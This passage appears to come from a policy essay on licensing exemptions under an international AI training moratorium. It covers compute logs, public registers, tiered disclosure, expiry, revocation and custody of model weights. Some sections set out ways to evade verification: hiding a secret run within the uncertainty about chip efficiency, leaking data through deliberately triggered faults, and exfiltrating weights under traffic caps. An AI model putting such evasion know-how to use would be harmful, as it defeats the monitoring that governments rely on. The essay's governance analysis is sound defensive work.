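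*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that checks a training run as it happens. At every update, the program adds a fingerprint of the model to a signed record, and it occasionally replays an update to check it. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and it lengthened training of the largest by at most 19%. The consortium's model is 25 times larger than the largest one they tested. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program, although it runs alongside the developer's own code.

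The re-runs also need a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call "a tall order". Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would have each side supply hardware it trusts and then compare the results. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that checks on data centres appear possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Until then, an authority would have to rely heavily on people at the site. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant.

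### Reading the log on day 10

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not carried out a forbidden run. The developer would produce verified records of everything its data centres ran, and the computing in those records would have to add up to the data centres' total capacity. A daily log lets inspectors do a simpler version of this check for the consortium.

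- Declared rate: 1.58×10^18 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.37×10^23 FLOP a day.
- Expected total on day 10: about 1.37×10^24 FLOP.
- Expected training data used by then: each token takes 6 × 5×10^10 = 3×10^11 FLOP, so the model should have processed about 4.6 trillion of its 10 trillion tokens.

Falling behind schedule is not suspicious in itself. Temperature changes alone can shift a cluster's speed by 1% to 2% over a day, according to research cited by Kimpson and colleagues, and faults can reduce it by tens of percent for hours. Inspectors should worry about time when the chips were busy but the log does not show what they were doing. These limits seem reasonable:

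| Unexplained compute by day 10 | Share of expected total | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.7×10^22 FLOP | Up to 2% | Inspectors make a note of it |
| 2.7×10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | 2% to 7% | The consortium explains in writing within a day |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | More than 7% | The consortium pauses the run while inspectors investigate |

The allowed gap in reported compute should be no larger than the MIRI draft agreement's cap on post-training, because a larger gap could hide a forbidden run. The authority should set the limit in FLOP, because a fixed percentage would allow a bigger secret project as the run went on. The limit must also leave room for ordinary variation. The cluster can do 10^22 FLOP in under two hours, so even a 2% gap could hide a run that should have had its own approval. The authority would have to rely on random re-runs to deter such hidden runs.

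Suppose the log shows only 1.23×10^24 FLOP on day 10, a full day's work short. The consortium says that a network switch failed on day 6, that the chips were idle for 14 hours, and that engineers then had to repeat 10 hours of unsaved training. Inspectors can check whether power use dropped for 14 hours, whether the supplier has a record of the new switch, and whether the data log shows the same batches going through twice. If the chips drew full power all day and nobody can show what they produced, the run should stay paused.

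A gap can also come from different ways of counting. To save memory, developers often have chips repeat calculations instead of storing the results. If the chips repeat every prediction step, they do eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, so a cluster running at 40% of its theoretical speed would make only as much progress as one running at 30% without the repetition. The useful training logged by day 10 would then be 1.03×10^24 FLOP, which is 25% below plan, without any cheating. The licence should therefore specify which operations count. The MIRI draft agreement's definition of FLOP does not mention repeated calculations.

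A dishonest developer could exploit uncertainty about how efficiently its chips work. Baker and colleagues put this efficiency at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of theoretical speed, and say there is no simple way to infer it from physical measurements. If the consortium declared 40% but achieved 50%, it could finish each day's declared work in about 19 hours. Over the run, it would have 7.5×10^23 FLOP left for a secret project. The authority could assume 50% to be safe, but an honest consortium at 40% could not then account for a fifth of its chips' time. A trial with inspectors present would give a better estimate, unless the developer ran it slowly on purpose.

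Inspectors and the consortium should agree in advance on what happens after a failed check. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification, points out that a mismatch does not show whether the cause was a technical error or cheating. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated every fault as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make cheating easy.

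### The burden on applicants

Most of the paperwork would cost little compared with the computing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 4,000 chips cost $192,000 a day, or about $4.2 million for the run. Pausing for a day at each of the two mid-run tests would add $384,000. Testing a saved copy while training continues would usually be better, although the consortium might do another 1.37×10^23 FLOP before the result arrived. If Liu and Sharma's method also slowed this run by 19%, it would add about four days and $800,000.

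Monitoring equipment could cost more. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests keeping the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For the consortium's $125 million of chips, the limits would be $12.5 million and $1.25 million. Even the lower limit is nearly a third of the cost of the run, so data-centre owners should install the equipment once and use it for many licences.

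Developers working under a general authorisation should have fewer duties. A developer training a model to read X-rays, using a well-known design, would probably only need to give notice before the run starts, report a daily FLOP total and submit a closing report. The authority could then give most of its attention to runs whose results are harder to predict.

### Trade secrets

Two rules in the MIRI draft agreement could conflict over a saved version of the model. Article X requires the CTB to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. But Article XIII says governments will not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If Article X applies to a version that the consortium hands over on day 7, two foreign governments could receive a working copy. The draft should state that Article XIII takes priority.

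It would be safer to keep the weights at the data centre and run the tests there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash, or fingerprint, of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could later use the hashes to check that the operator had not altered its records, without first seeing the records. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Some information could still leak. In the system described in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, somebody could send the inspectors one bit of information by deliberately triggering a fault, so the draft proposes a limit on the number of acceptable faults.

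The consortium is probably most worried about patient records, since it is a public body with no product to protect. A commercial laboratory has more to lose from disclosing its logs, because a competitor could use hourly figures for tokens and chip use to work out how efficiently the laboratory trains. The laboratory could send the authority daily totals and keep the hourly log sealed at the data centre, where inspectors would open it only if the totals did not match the power readings.

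## Public registers and their limits

The authority would keep most of the consortium's logs confidential, but other people need to know that the run exists and is legal. A public register listing each exempted run, with a few facts about it, would let them check. Foreign governments could consult it when they notice a large data centre operating. Researchers and journalists could see whether exemptions were becoming larger or more common, and applicants could look up how the authority had treated similar projects. An engineer who suspected an employer of illegal training could check whether the run had a licence before reporting it.

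These readers need different facts. A government wants the place and the dates, while a researcher tracking growth needs the size of every run in the same units. An applicant mostly wants the reasons for decisions, including refusals.

### The Stockholm Convention's register

The Stockholm Convention lists the exemptions available for each chemical it restricts, and a country that wants one registers for it. According to the Convention's *Specific Exemptions and Acceptable Purposes*, a body authorised by the government emails a form to the treaty's secretariat. The secretariat checks that an authorised body sent the form, that the exemption is available, and that the information is complete and unambiguous, then puts the entry on its website. The listed checks do not include whether the country needs the chemical.

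The treaty requires the register to include only the types of exemption, the countries that have them and the expiry dates. The published version has seven fields. This is one of Japan's entries for PFOA, a long-lived chemical used in products such as fire-fighting foam and water-repellent textiles:

| Field | Japan's entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Use in invasive and implantable medical devices |
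| Party | Japan |
| Expiry date | 26 February 2030 |
| Estimated quantity | About 44 tonnes a year |
| Purpose | Invasive and implantable medical devices |
| Reason | A replacement for an eye implant is still under development |
| Remarks | None |

The entry leaves out the manufacturer, the factory and any evidence about the replacement. The quantity is also unclear, because Japan lists the same figure, 44 tonnes, for a second exemption to make a pharmaceutical ingredient, and a reader cannot tell whether the country uses 44 tonnes or 88 in total.

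Most entries give less information than Japan's. The main table of the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* for PFOA has 21 entries, and only Japan's two give a quantity. The rest have phrases such as "Unknown" or "Not provided", which the secretariat evidently accepts as complete. South Korea justifies all ten of its entries by saying it needs more time to phase PFOA out of fire-fighting foam, although the entries also cover microchips, car interiors and medical devices. Argentina registered an exemption for medical devices because its health ministry did not know whether any of them contained the chemical.

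Some countries can report in more detail when they have the data. In the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* for decaBDE, a flame retardant, South Korea reports using 647 tonnes a year, with 459 for flame retardants, 116 for adhesives and 72 for other uses. The European Union and Britain leave the quantity field blank.

The register is still useful. Because the forms are public, anyone can see that South Korea copied its reasons and that Argentina was guessing. Old entries also remain visible. The Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* for two other flame retardants still lists Canada's exemption for recycling products that contain them, which Canada withdrew in February 2020. But readers can only count exemptions and can't tell whether countries are using more or less of a chemical under them.

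An AI authority could fairly easily avoid blank entries in its register by filling them in itself instead of relying on applicants. It would already have the figures from the licence and the closing report, and for runs under a general authorisation it could use the developers' notices. It should also list refusals, because applicants need to learn from failed applications as well as successful ones.

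### Mercury products and high-risk AI

The Minamata Convention, which restricts mercury, has a simpler register. For each exemption, it lists the country, the products or processes, the expiry date and a link to an explanation, but no quantities. Some entries are broad. Ghana registered to make, import and export every type of mercury product on the treaty's phase-out list. India registered for the same activities and products until 2025, then obtained an extension to 2030 for only four groups of products, including switches and certain measuring devices. Readers can see that India's exemption has narrowed, but not how much mercury that saved.

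The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools or to manage workers. The database lists permitted products rather than exemptions from a ban, but it goes further than either treaty in naming companies. Article 71 of the Act requires most of it to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable.

| | Stockholm | Minamata | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
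| Who supplies the entry | The government | The government | The provider, or a public body that uses the system |
| Names the company | Not as a rule | No | Yes |
| Quantity | Estimate, often missing | No | No |
| Reason | A sentence or two | Separate document | Only for systems that the provider considers not high-risk |
| Non-public part | No | No | Yes |

A provider that uses an exception in the Act to treat its system as not high-risk must still register it. The provider makes that judgment itself, much as a developer would decide that its run qualifies for a general authorisation. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the provider must name the condition it relies on, but since the 2026 amendments it no longer has to explain in the register why the system meets that condition. An AI authority should require that explanation, since a false claim is easier to spot when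 the developer has to give details.

Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Under the Act's original wording, as given by SpringLex (2024), providers of these systems fill in only seven of the usual thirteen fields, omitting several details including the description of the system's data and how it works. Those officials therefore learn less about a police system than the public learns about one for schools. For sensitive training runs, an AI authority should collect every field but show it to fewer people.

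Nobody can yet say how well the European database works. The rules for these high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. However, the amendments did not change the date of a separate article on registration. Companies might therefore have had to register by 2 August 2026, according to a report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*.

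### Reasons to withhold information

A competitor would not need the hourly log to work out how efficiently a developer trains. For the consortium, the size of the run, the number of chips and the dates would be enough:

- Theoretical capacity: 3.96×10^18 FLOP per second × 22 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.5×10^24 FLOP.
- Efficiency: 3×10^24 ÷ 7.5×10^24 = 40%.

If the register instead gave the size as between 10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP, the answer could be anywhere from 13% to 66%, a range too wide to help a competitor. A commercial laboratory would care about this difference, though the consortium might not.

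If a register published the address, the finishing date and the list of people with access, thieves could work out where to find a new model, when it would be ready and whom to bribe. Training data can include patient records or classified documents, which the authority cannot publish. Staff names also need some care. The EU database includes contact details for the people who register a system, but an exemption register could list an office instead.

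News that one country has licensed a 10^26 FLOP run might also lead rival governments to demand a licence of their own or start a secret project. This is a real danger for a handful of very large runs, but secrecy can make it worse. Rival intelligence agencies may well notice the data centre, and they will probably assume the worst if they don't know its purpose. For a medical run three times the limit, publicity is more likely to reassure them.

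### Graded access in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows degrees of disclosure between publishing a fact and hiding it. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, lets the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) require only the minimum information it needs to do its job, from both civil and military sites. The OPCW must also sort confidential material by sensitivity, and may release it only through procedures that the treaty's members have approved.

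According to a handbook supplement by the OPCW (2008), officials grade information mainly by the damage that disclosure could do to a country, a company, a person or the treaty itself, and by the advantage it could give somebody else. These factors would work well for AI. Disclosing the consortium's name would do little damage and give nobody an advantage, so the name can be public. Disclosing a saved copy of the model could do serious damage and would give a competitor a large advantage, so very few people should have access to it.

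Part C of the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets a country point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection, and protect them as long as it still demonstrates that it is complying with the treaty. A hospital could similarly hide patients' names from inspectors while letting them confirm that the files are medical scans.

### What the MIRI draft agreement would disclose

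The MIRI draft agreement also has graded access, but it depends more on who is reading than on what the information is. The United States and China get everything that the CTB receives or produces. The Executive Council can invite other countries of its choice to its discussions and give them relevant sensitive information. The CTB is allowed but not required to tell governments which tests it ran on finished models and to give them a summary of the results.

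The public depends on the Director-General for detailed information, which he or she may release if this might be "necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction". That wording suits a warning about a dangerous model, but it is a poor test for whether to announce that a hospital has permission to train a model. The United States or China could perhaps veto even a warning.

None of the draft's articles on training, monitoring or testing creates a public register, which could endanger a country hosting an authorised run. Suppose Argentina and Brazil are both parties to the agreement, and Argentina learns from its own intelligence that 4,000 chips in Brazil are training something large. An unauthorised run of that size could, as a last resort, justify an attack on the data centre, but Argentina has no list showing whether the CTB authorised this one. It can ask Brazil, but it then has to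 trust the answer or take the matter to the Council. With a public register, any government could check within a minute whether the run was authorised.

Under the draft, a country that sabotages a data centre must publish its purpose and targets. It seems odd that nobody has to publish that a training run is legal, when doing so might prevent the attack.

Scher and colleagues recognise the tension between secrecy and disclosure, and note that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports despite its duty to protect industrial secrets. This precedent supports publishing considerably more than their draft requires. In the meantime, Brazil could run a national register, although Argentina might want someone other than Brazil to confirm the entries.

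### The consortium's entry in three tiers

Suppose the consortium reapplies with a proper comparison against an adapted open model and gets its exemption. Its register entry could have three tiers. The public would see only the first, governments in the agreement would see the first two, and inspectors would see all three.

| Field | Public | Governments | Inspectors | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
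| Identity | Consortium's name, country, purpose and expiry date | Nothing further | Nothing further | Whoever gets an exception to a ban should answer for it publicly |
| Decision | Summary of reasons and dissents | Full decision | Application file | Later applicants need the reasoning, but not the confidential evidence |
| Compute | 10^24 to 5×10^24 FLOP | Limit of 3×10^24 FLOP | Hourly logs | A range shows how far the run exceeds the ban without revealing efficiency |
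| Training data | Types of data and the hospitals that supplied them | Amount of each type | Supervised access to the data | Patients have a right to know that their hospital took part, but few people need to see the records |
| Site | Country | Address and number of chips | Floor plan and serial numbers | Governments must be able to match the run to what they observe |
| Dates | Month training starts | Exact dates | Daily progress | The finishing date tells a thief when to strike |
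| Safety tests | Names of tests, pass or fail | Scores | Saved models and test questions | Scores could show what the model might be misused for |
| Weights | Whether the consortium may publish them | Organisations that hold copies | Location of each copy and who can use it | A full list would guide thieves |
| Incidents | Short account after repairs | Notice within a day | Full report | Early publicity could help someone exploit the weakness |
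| Contact | An office | A named official | Staff on duty | Engineers should not become targets for bribery |

The middle tier is less private than it looks. If 100 governments can read it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year (both invented figures), the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The authority should therefore put information in this tier only if it could accept that information becoming public. A commercial laboratory could reasonably ask for rounded dates and chip numbers, since governments could otherwise repeat the efficiency calculation.

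This arrangement would also require a change to the MIRI draft agreement. The United States and China would have to accept that their inspectors could examine the most sensitive material on site but not send it home. They may refuse, because each wants its own analysts to check the evidence. But other countries would be much more willing to apply for licences if they did not have to hand their training code to two foreign governments.

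### Delayed publication and annual totals

Some facts are sensitive only for a while. The authority could publish the exact compute and chip numbers two years after the run, when most competitors would have newer hardware and methods. Researchers could then check whether the ranges in the register had been accurate. Delayed publication would not work for the location of the weights, which stays sensitive for as long as anybody has a copy.

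The basic entry has to appear before training starts, so that outsiders can question a run before the model exists. If the authority updated the register only every 90 days, a 22-day run starting on a random date would have about a 76% chance (68 ÷ 90) of beginning and ending between updates. For a very large run that might provoke rivals, the authority could withhold the public entry until training ended, but it should still notify other governments before training starts. It should also publish the number of entries it is withholding, so that outsiders can tell if delay is becoming routine.

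Annual totals are another compromise. In 1998 the Danish authorities assessed 60 bromine compounds that can serve as flame retardants. Eight were in the national product register. The Danish EPA published their combined consumption, 4.7 tonnes, but kept the details of their use confidential. An AI authority could similarly publish the number of training runs and their total compute for each purpose. This would show whether exemptions were growing, but applicants would not learn how the authority decides.

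Totals can give away secrets when there are only a few runs. Suppose the authority reports 2.3×10^25 FLOP for four exempted runs, three of which already have exact figures in the register:

- Published runs: 3×10^24 + 4×10^24 + 5×10^24 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP.
- Withheld run: 2.3×10^25 − 1.2×10^25 = 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

If a combined figure covers withheld runs by only two developers, each could subtract its own run and learn the size of the other's. The authority should therefore publish a combined figure only when it covers withheld runs by at least three developers, and otherwise add the amount to the next year's total.

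## Expiry, renewal and revocation

The public register would show when the consortium's permission ends. Somebody has to set that date, decide whether the consortium may extend it, and plan for what happens to the model, which will still work after the permission ends. The Stockholm and Minamata conventions have written rules on expiry and extension, and their parties have some experience of using them, but neither convention covers a product that its holder can copy.

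### How chemical exemptions lapse

Exemptions under the Stockholm Convention normally end five years after the restriction on a chemical takes effect, so a country that registers four years after that date gets only one year. The convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* allows the parties to extend an exemption by up to five years. Once no country is registered for a type of exemption, no country can register for it again. The parties have closed the exemptions for the flame retardant HBCD, the wood preservative pentachlorophenol and the pesticide endosulfan this way, according to a decision on InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties.

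The Minamata Convention is stricter. Its exemptions end five years after a product's phase-out date, and the treaty allows only one extension.

| | Stockholm | Minamata |
|---|---|---|
| First term | Up to five years after the restriction takes effect | Up to five years after the phase-out date |
| Extensions | Up to five years, with no stated limit on how many | One, of up to five years |
| Latest possible end | None stated | Ten years after the phase-out date |
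| Deadline for requests | 12 months before the meeting that decides | Two months before, preferably six |
| Countries that have asked | One | Three |
| Countries refused | None | None |

South Korea is the only country to have used the Stockholm procedure, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. It asked for more time to use fire-fighting foams containing PFOA or a related chemical, PFOS, and the parties gave it four more years, until June 2030. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)50* (2025) explains that Korea had already banned the manufacture, import and sale of these foams but still had stocks. Petrochemical plants and airports might need them for a large fire. The permission outlasted production because the foam still existed. Trained models will create the same problem, but unlike the foam, they may never be used up or destroyed.

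Thirteen countries registered exemptions under the Minamata Convention for mercury products with a 2020 phase-out date. Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for extensions in 2025, and the parties granted all three in the convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025). The Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6* (2025) reports that several delegates doubted the requests met the treaty's criteria. IPEN, a network of environmental groups, told the meeting that countries had already had more than enough time. At the same meeting, the parties adopted their first timetable for such requests in the convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025).

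Far more exemptions have evidently ended through expiry than through refusal. The other ten countries let their mercury product exemptions lapse. The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* lists PFOA exemptions that ran out between 2023 and 2025 for the European Union, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, New Zealand and Vietnam.

Having to reapply also made countries ask for less. Like India, Thailand narrowed its list; it dropped antiseptics. Bangladesh gave up its exemptions for manufacturing and kept only some for imports, a few of them just until 2027 or 2028. Some of the abandoned exemptions had probably been unnecessary for years, but by July 2025 no country had withdrawn one early, according to the Minamata Convention's *Extension of exemptions pursuant to article 6 of the Convention* (2025). A government loses nothing by keeping an exemption it doesn't use, so an AI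 authority should not expect developers to hand theirs back.

Mexico's exemption for pentachlorophenol had a doubtful purpose from the start. Mexico registered to make 6,800 tonnes a year for treating utility poles, with 99.98% of it going to the United States, because a company had a factory in Mexico. The exemption lasted until December 2021. A developer that has already built a data centre will be tempted to cite it as a reason for an exemption, and the authority should give that reason no weight.

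Expiry rules also do not stop the parties from adding exemptions later. In 2023 they banned UV-328, a chemical used in car parts and industrial coatings. In 2025, after a proposal from Ethiopia, they reopened the listing to allow its use in sealant tape and adhesives for aircraft, according to South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment. A critic in Down To Earth's *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* had warned that this could lead countries to reopen other bans. The aircraft industry may have had a real need that nobody noticed in 2023, but new classes of exemption under an AI moratorium should still go through at least as much review as the original ones.

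### What a licence should limit

A licence for a training run should state when the run may start, when it must finish, how much compute it may use, where it takes place and what the model is for. For the consortium, the limits might be:

| Term | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Within 90 days of approval | Training methods improve while the licence sits unused |
| End | 40 days after the start | The run needs 22 days, plus time for faults and pauses |
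| Total compute | 3×10^24 FLOP, plus 5% for repeating lost work | The consortium could otherwise describe extra training as repairs |
| Site | One data centre and a list of its chips | Inspectors can monitor only chips they know about |
| Purpose | Clinical use by named hospitals | The authority can act if the consortium sells a general chatbot |
| Method | The approved training code | A better method could produce a much more capable model |

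Permission to use the finished model should have a separate term, perhaps two years, because the hospitals will want to use the model long after training ends. To renew the permission, the consortium could file a report like the one the Minamata Convention requires. That report covers why a country still needs its exemption, what it is doing to end that need, what alternatives exist, and how it will safely store and dispose of its mercury. For AI, the last item would cover safe storage and disposal of the model's weights. The authority should refuse renewal if an adapted open model now works as well.

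The MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets no expiry date for the carve-outs in Article IV, so they continue until somebody ends them. Emergency changes to the compute thresholds are temporary by default. Under Article III, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires the support of both the United States and China.

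Ending a carve-out could be difficult, because either China or the United States could probably veto the withdrawal of one that its own companies were using. An expiry date would solve this without changing the veto, because the carve-out would end automatically unless both governments agreed to renew it.

### The cost of starting late

Better training methods loosen a fixed FLOP limit over time, and the size of this drift is easy to calculate. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then a run of *C* FLOP that starts *t* years late is worth *C* × *g*^*t* FLOP at the original date. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of about threefold a year. If the consortium waited 18 months to start:

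- Improvement in methods: 3^1.5 ≈ 5.2.
- Value of the licence: 3×10^24 × 5.2 ≈ 1.6×10^25 FLOP.

The reviewers would have approved a run at three times the Strict Threshold, but the consortium would get the equivalent of a run at sixteen times the threshold.

Newer estimates vary. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale and found a rate faster than in earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a halving of the compute needed for a given performance every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3,360 times over roughly a decade, lower than an earlier estimate of 22,000 times. The table converts these estimates into the value of the consortium's licence after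 18 months, and adds the fastest rate Barnett cites.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain in 18 months | Value of 3×10^24 FLOP after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, slow end | 1.8 | 2.4 | 7.2×10^24 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.0×10^25 |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3×10^25 |
| Scher and Thiergart | 3 | 5.2 | 1.6×10^25 |
| Tadepalli, fast end | 6.3 | 16 | 4.8×10^25 |
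| Barnett, fast end | 60 | 465 | 1.4×10^27 |

Even the slowest rate more than doubles what the reviewers approved, and the fastest takes a medical model past the 10^27 FLOP ceiling in *A Narrow Path*.

All these figures come from years of unrestricted research. A moratorium that also limits research into algorithms should slow the improvement, although AI that automates such research could speed it up. The averages also hide sudden jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer. What an unused licence allows in practice could barely change for a year, then grow several-fold because of one new idea. Gains were much smaller at small scales, perhaps only twentyfold over the decade at 10^16 FLOP, so the drift matters most for the large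 runs that need exemptions.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for a long licence. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, then after one year the consortium could train the model it originally described with 10^24 FLOP, an amount that needs only ordinary approval. If it still wanted to use 3×10^24 FLOP, it would be training a better model than the one the reviewers assessed, so they should review the licence again.

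Requiring training to start within 90 days limits the gain to about a third (3^0.25 ≈ 1.32). Tying the licence to the approved code should remove most of the remaining gain, though better training data could still help. The five-year terms of the chemical treaties would be far too long for a general authorisation with a fixed FLOP limit, since threefold annual progress would multiply its value by 243 over that period. A one-year term, with a new limit at each renewal, would be safer.

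### What remains after revocation

An operator can easily stop a training run, and inspectors can confirm from the power readings that the chips are idle. Taking back a finished model is much harder because copies can run on unmonitored hardware. The consortium's weights fit in the memory of two H100s, and the MIRI draft agreement leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, enough to run eight copies.

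The authority could keep the weights in custody, ban their use or order their deletion. These measures offer quite different guarantees:

| Measure | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Custody from the start of training | The authority can cut off every user at once, provided no copy has left the data centre | That nobody has stolen a copy, or that the host government will not seize the building |
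| Ban on use | Public services and law-abiding hospitals stop using the model | That nobody is running it privately on a few chips |
| Deletion | The copies that inspectors watched being erased are gone | That no other copies exist |

Under custody, the weights would stay in a monitored data centre, and hospitals would send scans there and receive answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives 100,000 answers a day of 2 kilobytes each, or 0.2 gigabytes. If the data centre capped daily outgoing traffic at twice that volume, a thief would need 500 days to send out the 100 gigabytes of weights using the spare capacity. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to 125 days, with some loss of quality. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing within that time, but the cap would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

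Custody works only if it begins before the first saved version exists. If hospitals have had their own copies for a year, collecting them is no more reliable than deleting them. Custody also makes hospitals depend on a connection, so emergency departments would need a backup. A data centre in Brazil protects the weights from the consortium's staff better than from the Brazilian government. Brazil and the authority could each hold half of an encryption key, but the weights would still be exposed while the model is running, because they have to be readable in the chips' memory.

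Deletion is still worthwhile for the twenty or so partly trained versions that the consortium would otherwise keep, because each could be stolen and most have no further use. Inspectors could certify the destruction of storage disks, as the MIRI draft agreement requires for old AI chips. However, although inspectors can count chips, they cannot tell from a destroyed disk whether copies of its data exist elsewhere.

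None of the three measures can do much once a model's weights are published. Someone with sixteen unmonitored chips running at 40% utilisation would need about six months to reach the MIRI draft agreement's cap on post-training, and could remove a model's safety training with far less computation. A licence should therefore forbid publication unless the authority is willing to let the model circulate forever.

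### Grounds for suspension and revocation

Suspension should be quick and need little proof, because the authority can reverse it. Revocation should need stronger evidence and a decision by people who did not order the suspension. Article IV of the MIRI draft agreement provides for pauses but does not say when an approval ends for good. An authority could use rules like these:

| Grounds | Order | Who gives it | How fast |
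|---|---|---|---|
| Large unexplained gap in the compute log, or failed monitoring equipment | Suspend training | Inspector on site | Within an hour |
| Suspected theft or break-in | Suspend training and lock the weights | Inspector on site | Within an hour |
| Test result above the licence's limit | Suspend training and use | Head of the authority | Same day |
| Evidence that a whole class of models is more dangerous than expected | Suspend every licence and general authorisation for the class | Head of the authority | Same day |
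| Refusal to admit inspectors | Suspend, then revoke if the refusal continues | Inspector, then a licensing panel | At once, then within three days |
| False statements in the application, secret training, or use for another purpose | Revoke | Licensing panel | Within 30 days, after hearing the developer |
| A danger that no change to the project can fix | Revoke, even if nobody is at fault | Licensing panel, on the technical board's findings | Within 30 days, after hearing the developer |

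A late report or a broken power meter should lead to a fine or a repair, not revocation. Otherwise developers would have a strong reason to hide small mistakes.

A thirty-day suspension would also cost the consortium about $5.8 million at the assumed $192,000 a day, more than the training run itself. If an inspector suspends a run over a gap in the log, the order should lapse after three days unless a senior official confirms it. After a suspected theft or a dangerous test result, the run should stay stopped until an official signs a release, because a missed deadline would not make the model safer.

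Some developers will lose a licence through no fault of their own. The consortium might report that its model had learned to design toxins, then lose its licence and $4.2 million worth of training. The authority should refund at least part of that, since a developer who expects to lose everything may not report the next unexpected dangerous capability. It should not give refunds to developers who lied or trained in secret. The consortium could appeal in either case, but the model's weights should stay locked during the appeal.

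### Exemptions and the end of the moratorium

Exemptions also have to end or change when the moratorium does. Finke separates conditions for raising a compute limit from conditions for ending the agreement. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including the main nuclear and biological weapons agreements, lists specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

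Raising the limit would make some exemptions unnecessary. If the Strict Threshold rose to 5×10^24 FLOP, anyone could apply for ordinary approval to train a model of the consortium's size. There would then be little reason to keep the consortium's weights in custody, unless tests had found something dangerous in them. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP under an exemption would still be far above the new limit, so the conditions of its exemption should stay in place.

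If the agreement ended altogether, custody and the ban on publication would probably end with it. A model trained in the fourth year could be free of all conditions in the fifth, whether or not it was safe. Each country should therefore also write the conditions into national law, so that they last as long as the weights do.

Finke would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. That is shorter than most notice periods in the 86 agreements Finke cites, and equals the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre so far. It is also long enough for five 22-day training runs. The authority should therefore suspend a country's exemptions as soon as the country gives notice. Otherwise, the country could spend its last months in the agreement legally training models to use after it leaves.

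An approaching end date also changes what applicants want. Finke expects that developers who are confident an agreement will not be renewed will spend its final months preparing for larger projects. An exempted run would help them prepare, since it keeps a team and a large cluster working together. Applications in the last year deserve extra suspicion, particularly from companies that had shown no earlier interest in medicine.

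Some exemption holders may want the moratorium to continue. A company with permission to train large medical models has an advantage over every competitor without it. Finke warns that somebody may spend money to keep an agreement in place after development has become safe. Short licences, open to any qualified applicant, would reduce exemption holders' advantage.

Exempted runs could help governments decide when to relax the limit, because they would show how somewhat larger models behave. But Finke doubts that a lack of incidents under a moratorium is enough to show that development would be safe without one. The exempted models would be a particularly poor sample, since reviewers would have chosen them for being safe. Results from exempted safety research would be more useful, especially if they showed that a method for controlling small models also worked on larger ones.

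According to Finke, a fixed time limit is easy to verify but a poor measure of whether the danger has passed, while progress in safety is a better measure but harder to verify. An individual exemption can use both. For example, the consortium's permission to use its model could end after two years, or earlier if a safer and equally good alternative became available.

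## Appeals and challenges

A developer may complain that the authority wrongly refused or revoked its licence, or a government may complain that a developer in another country should never have received one. If the review is slow, the developer pays for idle chips while it waits, and the training run that the government objects to may finish before a decision is made.

### Appeals by applicants

Suppose reviewers refuse the medical consortium an exemption because they think an adapted open model would work just as well, and the consortium believes they misread its test results. The consortium could ask the authority to reconsider its decision, appeal to an independent tribunal, or sue in a national court.

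| Route | Likely time | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
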